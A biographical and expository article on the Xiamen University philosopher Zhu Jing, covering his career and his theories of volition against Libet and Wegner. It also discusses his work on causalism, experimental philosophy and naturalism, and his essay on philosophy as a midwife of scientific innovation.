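# Zhu Jing (朱菁): career and work in the philosophy of mind, cognitive science and artificial intelligence

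## Education, academic posts and fields of research

Zhu Jing (朱菁) is a Chinese philosopher at Xiamen University in Fujian province. Zhu is his family name, and in English he publishes as Jing Zhu. Most of his work in English is about volition, the act of will that leads from a decision to a bodily action. He has also written in Chinese about what philosophy and the sciences can offer each other, and he lectures on artificial intelligence (AI).

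The work on volition spans three neighbouring disciplines. Philosophy of mind is the study of what thoughts, feelings and consciousness are, and how they relate to the brain and the rest of the body. Philosophy of action concerns what makes a movement something a person does, such as raising an arm, rather than something that happens to the person, such as a shiver. Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, remember, reason and decide, and it draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, computer science and philosophy.

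Another philosopher of science also publishes as Jing Zhu, a professor at East China Normal University who, according to the research index X-MOL, received a doctorate in the history of science from Peking University in 2008. The papers on open science and on chemistry under this name are by that professor, not by Zhu of Xiamen.

### Degrees

Zhu studied computer science before philosophy. According to Southeast University's *October 27th Speech* (2017), the announcement of a guest lecture, he took a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology at the University of Science and Technology of China, then a master's in philosophy at the graduate university of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He was also a postdoctoral visiting scholar. He received his doctorate, in philosophy, in 2003, according to the author's note to *The Conative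 Mind* (2012), his short book on the will.

Waterloo was a good place for a philosopher with a computing degree because Paul Thagard, who works on scientific reasoning and computer models of thought, directed its Cognitive Science Program from 1995 to 2014. Thagard had similar training in both fields, with a doctorate in philosophy from Toronto and, eight years later, a master's in computer science from the University of Michigan, according to his online CV (Thagard, 2025). His textbook *Mind*, an introduction to cognitive science, was published in Chinese in 1999 by the press of the university where Zhu had taken his first degree.

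Zhu and Thagard wrote at least two pieces together. "Emotion and Action" appeared in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2002, while Thagard held a Canadian research grant (2000–2005) for work on coherence and emotion. Their chapter on acupuncture appeared in 2003 in a volume about how people deliberately change their concepts. The chapter's title also refers to incommensurability, a standing problem in the philosophy of science. This is the idea that two theories may divide up their subject so differently that nobody can compare them claim by claim. Acupuncture is an obvious test case because traditional Chinese medicine explains it in terms that Western physiology does not share.

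In *Intention and Volition* (2004), Zhu thanks Thagard and several others for reading earlier drafts. This acknowledgement and the joint papers show that Zhu and Thagard worked closely together in the Waterloo years. Thagard may also have supervised Zhu's dissertation, but these sources do not confirm it.

### Beijing, Guangzhou and Xiamen

In 2003, the year of his doctorate, Zhu presented *Is conscious will an illusion?* at three American meetings, according to the paper's acknowledgements (Zhu, 2004): the Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Atlanta on April 17, the Central Division of the American Philosophical Association in Cleveland on April 25, and the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Pasadena on June 19. The philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Thomas Polger commented on it at the Cleveland and Pasadena meetings. Two of the three societies bring together philosophers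 and psychologists, and he chose journals that also span the two fields. Besides this paper and "Intention and Volition", he published three more articles on the will in 2003 and 2004, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, *Philosophical Psychology* and *Consciousness and Cognition*.

Zhu gave his affiliation as the Graduate School of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing when his paper on conscious will came out in *Disputatio* in May 2004. "Intention and Volition" carries the same affiliation. The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* printed it in the June 2004 issue, about a year after he finished at Waterloo, and Cambridge University Press put it online on January 1, 2020.

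The arrival dates for most of Zhu's career come from affiliations printed on his papers, so he may have moved to an institution a few months or a few years before the date given. He was at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou by the spring of 2007, when the abstract of his *Mental Action and Causalism* appeared under that affiliation. He was still there in May 2012, by then as a professor in both the Department of Philosophy and the Institute of Logic and Cognition.

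He moved to Xiamen at some point in the following five years. In October 2017, when Southeast University invited him to speak, he was already dean of Xiamen's College of Humanities. He was also a distinguished professor of the Chang Jiang Scholars Program, which China's Ministry of Education set up to support leading academics at Chinese universities. His evening lecture at Southeast was about AI, and its title referred to four basic issues.

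His most recent title is Nanqiang Distinguished Professor at Xiamen University. The Advanced Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China introduced him this way in a November 2025 notice and did not mention a deanship (AI-HSS, 2025). The institute added that national and Fujian provincial talent programmes had selected him, but did not name them. The national programme could be the Chang Jiang scheme.

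Zhu has also kept a tie to Beijing. *Jing ZHU*, his staff profile at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS), describes him as professor and affiliated faculty. The profile gives a Xiamen email address and links to a Xiamen web page, so Xiamen is evidently his main post and Beijing his secondary one. UCAS is the present name of the institution where he took his master's degree, before his doctorate, and where he worked in 2004.

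Zhu's publications from the Xiamen years differ in character from the early ones. Zhu's entry in Xiamen University's database of scholars lists five publications from 2018 to 2021, four of them in Chinese. One of the four, written with Shu Zhuo (舒卓) for a philosophy of science journal, is about whether evidence is a mental state. Two are pieces for the newspaper *Chinese Social Sciences Today*, one on possible ways of making analytic philosophy Chinese and the other on philosophical naturalism, the view that philosophy is continuous with the sciences. The fourth is an essay on philosophy and innovation for the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, whose readers are mostly scientists and research administrators.

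The fifth item, in English, appeared in *Mind & Language* in 2019. Zhu and a large international team, including Florian Cova, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich, investigated whether people across cultures treat a judgement of beauty as valid for everyone, as philosophers since Kant have often assumed. The database entry is too short to be a full bibliography, so it is not good evidence that he had stopped writing for English-language journals. It does show that he wrote for Chinese scientists and a general academic public, which he had not tried to do in his papers of 2003 and 2004.

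### Research fields, 2012 to 2025

Three descriptions of his research fields are available: the author's note from 2012, the lecture notice from 2025, and the undated Beijing profile.

| Field | Zhu, author's note (2012) | UCAS profile (undated) | AI-HSS notice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of science | yes | yes | yes, together with technology |
| Philosophy of action | yes | no | yes |
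| Philosophy of mind | no | yes | no |
| Cognitive science | yes | yes | as the philosophy of cognitive science |
| Moral psychology | yes | no | no |
| Epistemology | no | yes | yes |
| Philosophy of AI | no | no | yes |
| History of analytic philosophy | no | no | yes |

Only the philosophy of science and some form of cognitive science appear in all three columns. Moral psychology, the study of how people form moral judgements and motives, is not listed after 2012. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, is added, as is the history of analytic philosophy, a tradition of close argument and conceptual analysis. The philosophy of AI appears only in 2025, when AI-HSS listed it with the philosophy of cognitive science as one of two specialities within the philosophy of science and technology.

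A single list of research fields is weak evidence on its own, because such lists are written for particular occasions. The 2012 note accompanied a book on the will. The 2025 notice advertised a lecture on AI in scientific research, so the hosts had good reason to include AI among Zhu's fields. The lists are also incomplete. Two of them omit the philosophy of mind, although a theory of volition clearly belongs to it.

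Other evidence supports part of the change. The article on evidence belongs to epistemology, since it concerns whether what justifies a belief must be a state of the believer's own mind, such as an experience, or can be a fact in the outside world. The newspaper piece on analytic philosophy supports the new interest in that tradition, though not specifically in its history. Zhu's interest in AI predates the 2025 label. He studied computer science before philosophy, and he gave a public lecture on AI at Southeast University eight years before the notice appeared. However, he has far fewer known publications on AI than on action, so for now the philosophy of AI is better described as a field in which he lectures than as one in which he has a body of papers.

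### Offices in learned societies

AI-HSS listed five offices held by Zhu. He is a standing director of the Chinese Modern Foreign Philosophy Society, an association of scholars in China who study recent philosophy from other countries. A standing director of a Chinese society is ordinarily a member of its standing council, the smaller group that conducts business between full council meetings, and is not the society's head.

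Zhu heads two specialist committees, one for analytic philosophy and one for epistemology. Such committees organise conferences and keep researchers in the same field at different universities in touch.

The two remaining posts are deputy directorships of two committees, one for the philosophy of science and one for the philosophy of engineering. The first committee belongs to the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, whose name comes from an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels. Chinese universities long used "dialectics of nature" as the name for the field that other countries call the philosophy of science and technology. The philosophy of engineering is a smaller speciality concerned with how engineers design and build things, which it treats as more than the application of science.

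Chinese universities treat foreign philosophy and the philosophy of science and technology as separate branches of philosophy, each with its own degrees and journals. Zhu holds office in both branches, which is less common than holding several offices in one. Zhu's publications also span both, ranging from the analysis of intention to the uses of philosophy for scientists.

### The Elsevier list

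AI-HSS also noted that Zhu had appeared for consecutive years, under philosophy, in a ranking of highly cited researchers in China from the academic publisher Elsevier. According to Elsevier's account of the ranking, *Highly Cited Chinese Researchers*, the company has produced it every year since 2015 with the firm ShanghaiRanking Consultancy. The compilers start with every researcher whose latest paper in Scopus, Elsevier's database of academic publications, lists the address of an institution in mainland China, excluding Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macao.

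Despite its name, the ranking is not restricted by nationality. Wuhan University's *Professor Paul Patton* (2022) celebrated the listing of Patton, an Australian, under philosophy. According to the same announcement, Elsevier began treating philosophy as a separate category in 2020, so Zhu's appearances in that category cannot have begun earlier.

Nankai University (2024) counted 5,801 scholars in 84 disciplines in the list's 2023 edition, an average of about 69 per discipline. The disciplines differ greatly in size, and philosophy may well have fewer.

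The ranking measures how often other authors in the database cite a researcher's work, whether they build on it or attack it. In the humanities, Scopus covers English-language journals much more fully than Chinese ones. Zhu's ranking therefore probably rests largely on his English papers, above all those on volition, and is probably a poor guide to how widely Chinese readers have taken up the essays he wrote for them at Xiamen.

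## Volition, intention and the causes of action

Zhu's papers on volition defend the idea that acts of will explain voluntary behaviour. A person wills to raise an arm, for example, and the arm goes up. Many philosophers had held this view since at least Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century, but Zhu recounts in "Intention and Volition" that it lost much of its support in the twentieth, among psychologists as well as philosophers. He traces much of the lasting hostility towards the idea back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

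### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued against René Descartes' picture of the mind as something separate from the body, which Ryle called "the ghost in the machine". He treated acts of will as part of that picture and objected that nobody reports performing them. A woman can say what she did before lunch, but not how many acts of will it took. He also objected that nobody could explain how such a nonphysical event moves a muscle.

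His best-known objection is a regress. Suppose that pulling a trigger is voluntary because an act of will produced it. If that act of will was itself voluntary, an earlier act of will must have produced it, and another before that, without end. If it was not voluntary, it is hard to see how it could make pulling the trigger voluntary.

Some philosophers returned to acts of will from the 1970s on, but in 1992 Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele raised a different kind of objection, arguing that trying can explain everything philosophers use volition to explain. Zhu therefore had to show both that the concept of volition makes sense and that philosophers need it.

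### Three gaps between thinking and doing

In the abstract of *Understanding Volition*, Zhu (2004) defines volition as a "mediating executive mental process" that bridges the gaps between deliberation, decision and voluntary bodily action. The publisher's summary of his book *The Conative Mind* describes volitions as a special kind of mental action, which the agent performs consciously. The book shares its title with his 2003 dissertation, so he had probably worked out most of the theory by the time he left Waterloo.

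The idea of gaps comes from John Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001), which Zhu quotes at length in his paper on conscious will. Searle uses "gap" to mean a point where what came before is not enough to cause the next step.

On Zhu's theory, a person exercises volition in making a decision, in starting to act on it, and in keeping the action going. For example, a woman who wakes early on a cold morning may wonder whether to go for a run. She wants the exercise but also wants to stay warm, and these reasons don't settle the matter until she makes up her mind. If she decides to get up at seven, she may still be in bed at seven with her decision unchanged, and she then has to make herself get up. Twenty minutes into the run her legs ache, and having decided and started isn't enough to keep her running, so she has to make herself continue.

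These three activities do not obviously belong together. In a review of the neuroscience of volition, Roskies (2010) sorted the research under five headings: initiation, intention, decision-making, executive control and feeling. Zhu argues for a single concept partly on anatomical grounds. In "Intention and Volition" he reports that the three activities depend on some of the same brain structures, which are organised in an integrated way. This support is modest, because one brain region can take part in many tasks.

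Mele's rival account is simpler because it needs no extra act between intention and movement. He distinguishes an intention to act later from an intention to act now. At seven, the runner acquires the intention to get up now, and that intention starts the movement. Zhu draws on psychologists' studies of action slips, in which habit takes over, as when a man who means to stop at a shop drives straight home. Slips fit Zhu's theory because the man has an intention and still does something else. But Mele could answer that the man never formed the intention to turn toward the shop now, so slips do not decide between the two accounts.

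William James, whose *Principles of Psychology* Zhu cites repeatedly, also wrote about getting out of a cold bed. James thought people usually do it without any struggle or decision, and simply find that they have got up. If he was right, people often cross Searle's second gap without a conscious act, and Zhu's theory fits effortful actions better than easy ones.

### Does the theory escape the regress?

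"Understanding Volition" examines three sceptical arguments: that volition is a mystery, that it is an illusion, and that the concept is flawed. Ryle's regress argument is of the third kind. Zhu's definition seems open to it because it counts a volition as an action. If every action needs a volition, then each volition needs another, and so on without end.

The obvious way to stop the regress of volitions is to deny that every action needs one. Hugh McCann, whom Zhu cites, argued in the 1970s that a volition is an action in its own right, whereas a bodily movement is an action only because of the volition behind it. But exempting volitions looks arbitrary without an explanation. One can be drawn from Zhu's work on causalism, where he holds that a movement is an action because the agent guides it as it happens. If the same is true of mental acts, a person's willing is her own doing because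 she controls it as it happens, and she needs no earlier act of will.

Zhu introduces volition because a decision is not enough to cause a movement, which raises the related difficulty of whether a decision is enough to cause a volition. If it is, the decision causes the movement by way of the volition, and there was no real gap between them. If it is not, there is a further gap between deciding and willing. Zhu could reply that the agent simply wills, with nothing in between, but then a critic can say that the agent simply moves, without a separate volition.

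### Libet's experiment

In 1983, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet gave the sceptics an experimental argument. Haggard (2001) considered his experiment perhaps the most interesting scientific attempt to get past the conflict between neuroscience and the belief in free will.

Libet asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. During the task, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity. Gomes (1999) notes in *Volition and the readiness potential* that researchers already knew from work in 1965 that this potential precedes voluntary acts by about half a second or more.

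In Libet's averages for unplanned movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported urge about 200 milliseconds before. The brain activity preceded the urge by roughly a third of a second, and in some cases by up to a second, according to *Can Neuroscientists Measure Free Will?*, a popular account from Big Questions Online. Libet concluded that unconscious brain processes initiate voluntary acts, though he thought a person could still consciously veto the movement in the last fraction of a second. Many readers went further and concluded that conscious will only registers what the brain has already begun.

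Zhu replied in "Reclaiming Volition" (2003), and he summarises part of the reply in his paper on conscious will. He argued that the volunteers had formed a conscious intention at the beginning of the session, when they heard the instructions and agreed to follow them. That intention guided everything they did afterwards, so the brain activity just before each movement was not the only cause of that movement. Zhu also argued that the volunteers were reporting an urge to move, which the instructions had led them to look out for, rather than a decision to move.

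The point about instructions is sound, but it explains only why the volunteers moved their wrists at all. It doesn't explain the timing of each movement, which is what Libet was studying.

Zhu's bolder, positive proposal is that volition is the mental counterpart of the brain activity that precedes the movement. He supports this with theories about the supplementary motor area, a brain region involved in preparing movements. The proposal keeps volition as the initiator of action, but it is hard to reconcile with his definition of volition as a conscious act. If the readiness potential marks a volition, and the volunteers became aware of an urge about 350 milliseconds later, the volition began before they noticed anything. Zhu could say that they were conscious of willing before they could report it, or that a volition becomes conscious as it develops. Either answer would weaken the sense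 in which volition is conscious.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential largely reflects random fluctuations in brain activity. On their model, a person with no particular reason to move at any given moment moves when the fluctuations happen to cross a threshold. When researchers align many trials by the moment of movement and average them, the result looks like a steady build-up, even though the brain had not settled on moving when the build-up began. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told New Scientist (2012) that the model was a more satisfying explanation of the readiness potential but did not bring conscious free will "suddenly back into the picture".

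Philosophers have mostly come to agree with Zhu in rejecting the radical conclusions drawn from Libet's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many now regard those conclusions as conceptually and empirically faulty. But the fluctuation model does not help Zhu's own proposal, because if the early part of the signal is mostly noise, it is unlikely to be an act of will.

### Wegner and the illusion of conscious will

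In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner used a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to that of Libet's more radical readers. He argued that people infer that their will is at work rather than perceiving it. If a person thinks about an action before noticing it, the thought matches the action and no other cause is obvious, the person concludes that the thought produced the action. This conclusion is what willing feels like. In Wegner's view, unconscious processes may have produced both the thought and the action.

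Zhu first objects that people can have the feeling of willing even when the action fails. Someone who strains at a box too heavy to move still feels that she is trying. He adds a case from James, in which a patient with no feeling in one arm closes his eyes while someone holds the arm still. The patient is told to raise his hand to his head, and when he opens his eyes he is astonished to find that it has not moved.

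The example of the patient supports Zhu's argument less well than the example of the box. The patient had his eyes shut and believed that his hand had gone up, so he had both a thought and an apparent action to connect, as Wegner's account requires. The woman knows that the box has not moved, but she is still tensing her muscles, and Wegner could say that she infers her will from that.

Zhu's next objection, which is harder to answer, concerns Wegner's comparison of the inference with seeing one billiard ball strike another and judging that the first moved the second. People watching billiard balls don't feel that they are doing anything, so if the same mental process is at work in both cases, something else must explain why only action comes with a sense of agency. Zhu suggests that this is the activity of bridging Searle's gaps, which he thinks Wegner leaves out by treating the agent as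 a bystander to her own behaviour.

Wegner also relied on evidence that much of mental life is automatic. In the Stroop effect, for example, people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green, because they cannot help reading the word. Zhu accepts these findings but not Wegner's inference from them. Skilled typing is automatic in many ways, yet typists type on purpose and can stop. Even if conscious control accounts for only a small part of behaviour, that part includes planning, correcting errors, learning new skills and resisting temptation.

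The dispute ultimately depends on Wegner's comparison of conscious will to a ship's compass, which informs the crew but does not steer. Zhu answers that a compass belongs to a control system that also includes the pilot and the rudder, and a ship with a broken compass will take a different course. This gives the experience of willing a causal role, but a narrower one than the traditional theory needs, because a compass reading affects where the ship goes next, not the movement that produced the reading. Zhu concludes that conscious will may be an illusion if it is only an inference about causes, but may not be if it helps control action.

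### Zhu's case against causalism

Much of this defence seems to assume that mental events cause actions. Yet Zhu also argued against causalism, the view that a movement is an action because mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causalism as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

The words "in the right way" are there because of cases like one that Hendrickx (2023) retells in *Agentially Controlled Action*. A climber intends to let go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought horrifies him so much that he trembles and loses his grip. His intention caused the rope to slip, but losing his grip was not an action.

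Harry Frankfurt drew a general lesson from such cases in 1978. In a passage reproduced in University of Notre Dame lecture notes, he objects that causal theories are concerned with what happened before a movement when they should be concerned with the movement itself. He holds that the agent must be guiding the behaviour as it happens. His example is a driver who coasts downhill, content with her speed and direction. She does not touch the pedals or the wheel, but she is ready to do so if something goes wrong, and this readiness is enough to make the coasting her action.

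In *Passive Action and Causalism* (2004), Zhu follows Frankfurt. According to the abstract, Zhu uses emotional behaviour in the first half to show that "passive action" is not a contradiction. An example might be a woman who lets herself cry at a funeral when she could have held back. In the second half, Zhu argues that causalism may be unable to account for such actions and that Mele's defence of it fails.

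Mele's defence is the causalists' best answer. He suggests that the coasting driver has a standing intention to let the car roll, and that this intention sustains her behaviour even though she does nothing visible. He also offers a counterexample to Frankfurt, a reckless driver who has resolved to keep coasting whatever happens. This driver is coasting on purpose even though he is not prepared to intervene.

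According to Hendrickx, Zhu replies that a standing intention may undermine the action it is supposed to sustain. He proposes instead that action is a relation of guidance and control between an agent and her bodily movements. Certain underlying structures and their functions make this control possible, so he sees no need for a special causal power belonging to agents. Although a standing intention can sometimes get in the way, the ordinary coasting driver may still have one, and Zhu's reply does not explain the reckless driver.

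Zhu took the idea of ironic effects further in "Mental Action and Causalism" (2007), a journal article about attempts to control one's own mind. The abstract describes two cases, the first of which is attempts at mental control that backfire. Wegner had made this phenomenon famous with an experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. The person's intention helps to cause the thought, but she does not have the thought on purpose. A causalist can fairly answer that the intention did not cause the thought in the right way, because the thought is the opposite of what she intended, but causalists then have to explain what the right way is.

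Breathing is also a problem for the guidance view. Hendrickx points out that people can take control of their breathing at any moment, but the brainstem usually controls it. If readiness to intervene were enough for action, every breath would be an action, including those that nobody notices. He concludes that agents control a movement only when they actually intervene in it, often in small ways. Asma (2021), in *The Guidance Theory of Action*, also finds the existing versions of the view problematic. Other philosophers have built on the view, including Ezio Di Nucci in several works since 2011 and Marco Mattei, who extended it in 2025 to people acting together.

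The example of the coasting driver also limits the scope of Zhu's theory of volition. She is acting, but she makes no effort of will as the car rolls. If Zhu is right about her, people use volition when they have to decide, start or persist, but something can be an action without it.

### Emotion, intentions and functionalism

In *Emotion and action*, Zhu and Thagard (2002) criticised philosophers of action for neglecting emotion. They blamed this neglect on the assumptions that emotions are irrational, that they are passive, and that they have little effect on what people do. To challenge these assumptions, they cited neuroscience, including work by Antonio Damasio and research on the amygdala, a brain region important for fear. They argued that emotions affect how people start and control their actions, and concluded that emotion deserves a central place in theories of action.

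In "Intentions are Mental States" (2006), Zhu and the American philosopher Andrei Buckareff defended the claim in the title. The paper was evidently a reply to "The 'Mental State' Theory of Intentions" (2004). According to the 2004 paper's abstract, an intention is roughly the course of action that someone has adopted, not an attitude with the power to move them. The abstract contrasts intentions with resolve and anxiety, which people do speak of as moving them.

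Buckareff and Zhu returned to the subject in *The Primacy of the Mental in the Explanation of Human Action* (2009), a reply to Julia Tanney, who held that the circumstances are often enough to explain an action. For example, one can explain why Jane ran out of a building by saying that it was on fire. Buckareff and Zhu answer that this works only because the listener assumes that Jane believed it was on fire, whereas explaining a fire alarm's response to a fire requires no mention of beliefs. They cite studies by the psychologist Bertram Malle in which people gave the background to someone's reasons in only about 20% of their explanations of intentional behaviour and cited mental states in the rest.

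This position is only just compatible with Zhu's rejection of causalism. Buckareff and Zhu hold that reasons are mental states and that explanations of action must include them. They consider it a distraction from that debate to ask whether reasons explain actions by causing them. Yet they also write of what is "directly responsible" for an action, which is hard to understand except as a cause. In a footnote, they allow that it has become an open question whether machines such as computers can behave flexibly enough to count as acting for reasons, but they still agree with Descartes that reason is a general capacity, usable in any situation.

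"In Defence of Functionalism" (2006) is a five-page article in the journal *Philosophia*, and its length suggests that it is probably a reply to a particular critic. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system rather than what it is made of. Pain, for example, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and leads a creature to protect itself. Zhu's account of action is similar in that it explains an agent's control by the functions that underlying structures support.

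## What philosophy and science can do for each other

Zhu's papers on the will draw heavily on neuroscience and psychology. In July 2020 he wrote about the general view behind this practice in a newspaper essay, which Xiamen University lists as 以科学为师:哲学自然主义 ("Taking science as teacher: philosophical naturalism"). Six months later he published an article about what scientists can gain from philosophy, in which he cited the essay.

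### Naturalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), the current use of the word "naturalism" comes from American debates in the first half of the twentieth century. John Dewey, Ernest Nagel and other self-described naturalists held that nothing exists outside nature and that the scientific method suits every subject, including the human mind. The term no longer has a precise meaning, according to the same entry. Most philosophers today would accept those two claims in some form, so knowing only that a philosopher is called a naturalist tells us little about what they think.

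*Naturalisms* (2020) sorts current naturalist views into four families: metaphysical, logico-linguistic, epistemological and methodological. The differences matter because a philosopher can believe that everything is physical and still work without drawing on empirical research. Zhu's title, which presents science as the teacher, suggests a view about how philosophers should learn and work, and this is closest to the methodological family.

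The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave this kind of naturalism its best-known form. He held that philosophy is continuous with science, just as science is continuous with common sense. In 1969 he proposed that the theory of knowledge should become part of psychology and study how people get from the stimulation of their senses to theories about the world. Jaegwon Kim objected in 1988 that psychologists can explain how people form a belief without showing whether they have good reason to hold it. He argued that a theory that ignores whether people have good reason for their beliefs is no longer a theory of knowledge.

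Quine's idea has defenders in China. Chen, in *Philosophy as a Cognitive Enterprise*, argues that philosophers study the same world as scientists and that their methods refine those of common sense and science. He also rejects the usual division of labour, in which scientists say how things are and philosophers say how they ought to be. The Chinese version, *哲学作为一项认知事业* (2020), appeared five months before Zhu's essay.

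Zhou (2023), a colleague of Zhu's in the Xiamen philosophy department, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues in *科学革命与哲学的可能* ("Scientific revolution and the capacity of philosophy") that philosophers lost their authority to describe the world when modern science arose, and that many in Britain and America responded by imitating science. He accepts that philosophers may have good reason to leave nature to the scientists. In human affairs, however, he follows Martin Heidegger in placing philosophy closer to art, and considers scientific truth a poor model for philosophical truth.

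Zhou's objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. Experiments can't show much about what a poem reveals, but they do bear on volition. As a naturalist, Zhu took data on volition from science but still checked what scientists inferred from them. He accepted Daniel Wegner's evidence about automatic behaviour but not Wegner's conclusion about conscious will.

### Testing what philosophers take for granted

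Naturalists can also use scientific methods to test philosophers' assumptions. Philosophers often appeal to what "we" would say about an imagined case, usually without asking anyone outside their profession. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have surveyed ordinary people about such cases, and Zhu has taken part in this work.

The 2019 study in *Mind & Language*, with Florian Cova as first author, tested the assumption that someone who calls a thing beautiful expects everyone else to agree. Immanuel Kant pointed out that a man can happily say he likes a certain wine for himself, but thought it absurd to call a building beautiful "for me". Many later philosophers treated this expectation of agreement as a fact about common sense that any theory of beauty has to explain.

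Cova and Nicolas Pain had already questioned this in 2012. They described two people who disagree about whether something is beautiful, then asked whether one of them was right, both were right, both were wrong, or it made no sense to talk of being right. The 2019 team put the question to more than 2,000 people in 19 countries. The answers varied between countries, but overall most people did not treat their own judgements of beauty as right or wrong regardless of who disagreed.

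If most people don't share the belief, philosophers have less reason to build a theory of beauty around explaining it. A Kantian can reply that people describe their own practice poorly. Someone may answer that no one is right and then argue that a friend is wrong about a film. The survey measures what people say about disagreement, and Kant may have been describing how they behave when they disagree. A survey also can't settle whether judgements of beauty are valid for everyone, since the majority could be mistaken.

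A Jing Zhu, almost certainly the same person, also co-wrote at least two other studies with largely the same team. One concerns a puzzle that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time. In 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported responses to such cases from 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages, and found that the philosophers' verdict was widespread.

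The other study, published in 2020 with David Rose as first author, concerns the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace the planks of a ship one by one, and someone builds a second ship from the old planks. Philosophers disagree about which of the two is the original, and some consider the answer obvious. The team asked nearly 3,000 people in 22 countries, in 18 languages, and opinion was divided. The team concluded that people use both continuity of form and continuity of material to decide whether an object is still the same one, and weigh them differently.

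Philosophers had thus judged common opinion about knowledge fairly well, but common opinion about beauty badly. These results support the naturalist's advice to ask people what they think. They are weaker evidence of what Zhu himself contributed. Studies on this scale need researchers in each country to translate the questions and recruit people, so a place in a long author list does not show who designed the work or wrote up the argument.

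Surveys are less useful for the question in the title of Zhu's 2018 paper with Shu Zhuo, 证据是心理状态吗? ("Is evidence a mental state?"). When a thermometer reads 39 degrees and a doctor concludes that her patient has a fever, her evidence could be the reading itself or her experience of seeing it. A doctor who hallucinated the same reading would seem just as reasonable in believing that the patient had a fever, which supports the view that the evidence is the experience. But the reading has the advantage that two doctors can share and check it, as scientists expect to do with evidence, whereas nobody else can have her experience.

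In 2009, Zhu and Andrei Buckareff held that a person's reasons for acting are mental states. This does not settle whether reasons for belief are mental states too, because evidence has to support a conclusion as well as explain why someone reached it.

### Philosophy as midwife

In January 2021 Zhu turned to what philosophy can do for science in *Can Philosophy Be Midwife of Scientific Innovation?* (Zhu 2021), written for the scientists who read the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*. The metaphor goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates says he has no wisdom of his own but, like a midwife, helps others give birth to theirs.

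Zhu starts from the view that China already has one of the largest research efforts in the world but is still far from being a leading country in science and technology. He cites, among other sources, a ten-year comparison of major countries' research spending and results.

His answer to the question in the title is yes, though philosophers will not make the missing discoveries themselves. Philosophy "in its proper role" can help more Chinese scientists become philosopher-scientists, who may then play key roles in some of the original innovations that China needs. The argument depends on two causal claims, that philosopher-scientists are more likely to produce such innovations and that philosophy can help to produce such scientists.

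The term "philosopher-scientist" is best known from the title of a 1949 volume on Albert Einstein, which Zhu cites along with a collection of studies on Einstein's early years. In the 1949 volume, Einstein describes how he arrived at special relativity. He had to give up the belief that whether two distant events happen at the same time is the same for all observers. He said that reading David Hume and Ernst Mach helped him see that this belief was an assumption.

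He later illustrated the point with a train. Lightning strikes the track at two places, and a woman standing halfway between them sees both flashes together, so she judges the strikes simultaneous. A train passenger who is level with her when the lightning strikes is moving towards one flash and away from the other, so he sees the first one earlier. Light travels at the same speed for him as for her, and he was also halfway between the strikes, so he must conclude that one strike came first. Neither has made a mistake. Hendrik Lorentz had already worked out much of the mathematics. Einstein's contribution was to question what "at the same time" means, which is the kind of question philosophers ask.

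In a 1944 letter, Einstein wrote that philosophical insight distinguished "a mere artisan or specialist" from a real seeker after truth. According to Pigliucci, in *Without philosophy Einstein said he would have "contributed nothing"*, Einstein also said that he would have contributed nothing to science without philosophy.

However, a single success is weak support for a general rule, and Henri Poincaré's case complicates this one. In 1905 he was better known than Einstein as a philosopher of science. He had already questioned absolute simultaneity and described how to synchronise clocks with light signals. Philosophical skill may have helped both men, but Poincaré kept the ether, the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light, while Einstein dropped it.

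In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which Zhu also cites, Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a framework that they do not question, and do well to leave philosophy alone. When unsolved puzzles pile up and the framework stops working, they often turn to philosophical analysis to find out which of their assumptions is at fault. Kuhn's account fits Zhu's claim, which is only that philosophy can help with some innovations. It also implies that a philosophical education would make little difference to most scientists most of the time. The article's Chinese title refers to innovation in technology as well as science, but the example of Einstein offers little support for the claim about technology.

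### The debate in the Academy's journal

Zhu's article was one of several on philosophy and science that the *Bulletin* published in 2021. It immediately followed *Building Brain-bridge Between Scientists and Philosophers* (Bai 2021), by Bai Chunli, who had stepped down as president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences the month before. Bai called for an alliance between scientists and philosophers and made three policy recommendations for creating one. Bai also cited a 2009 paper by Paul Thagard, Zhu's former co-author, on why cognitive science and philosophy need each other.

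In *哲学与物理学相遇在量子世界* ("Philosophy and physics meet in the quantum world"), published in the same issue, Hao (2021) argued that basic metaphysical assumptions lie at the core of physical theories. Hao discussed three open problems: what a quantum state represents, what counts as an elementary particle, and whether time exists in a theory of quantum gravity. On this view, philosophers can work on the same problems as physicists, which is a larger role than the midwife's role Zhu gives them.

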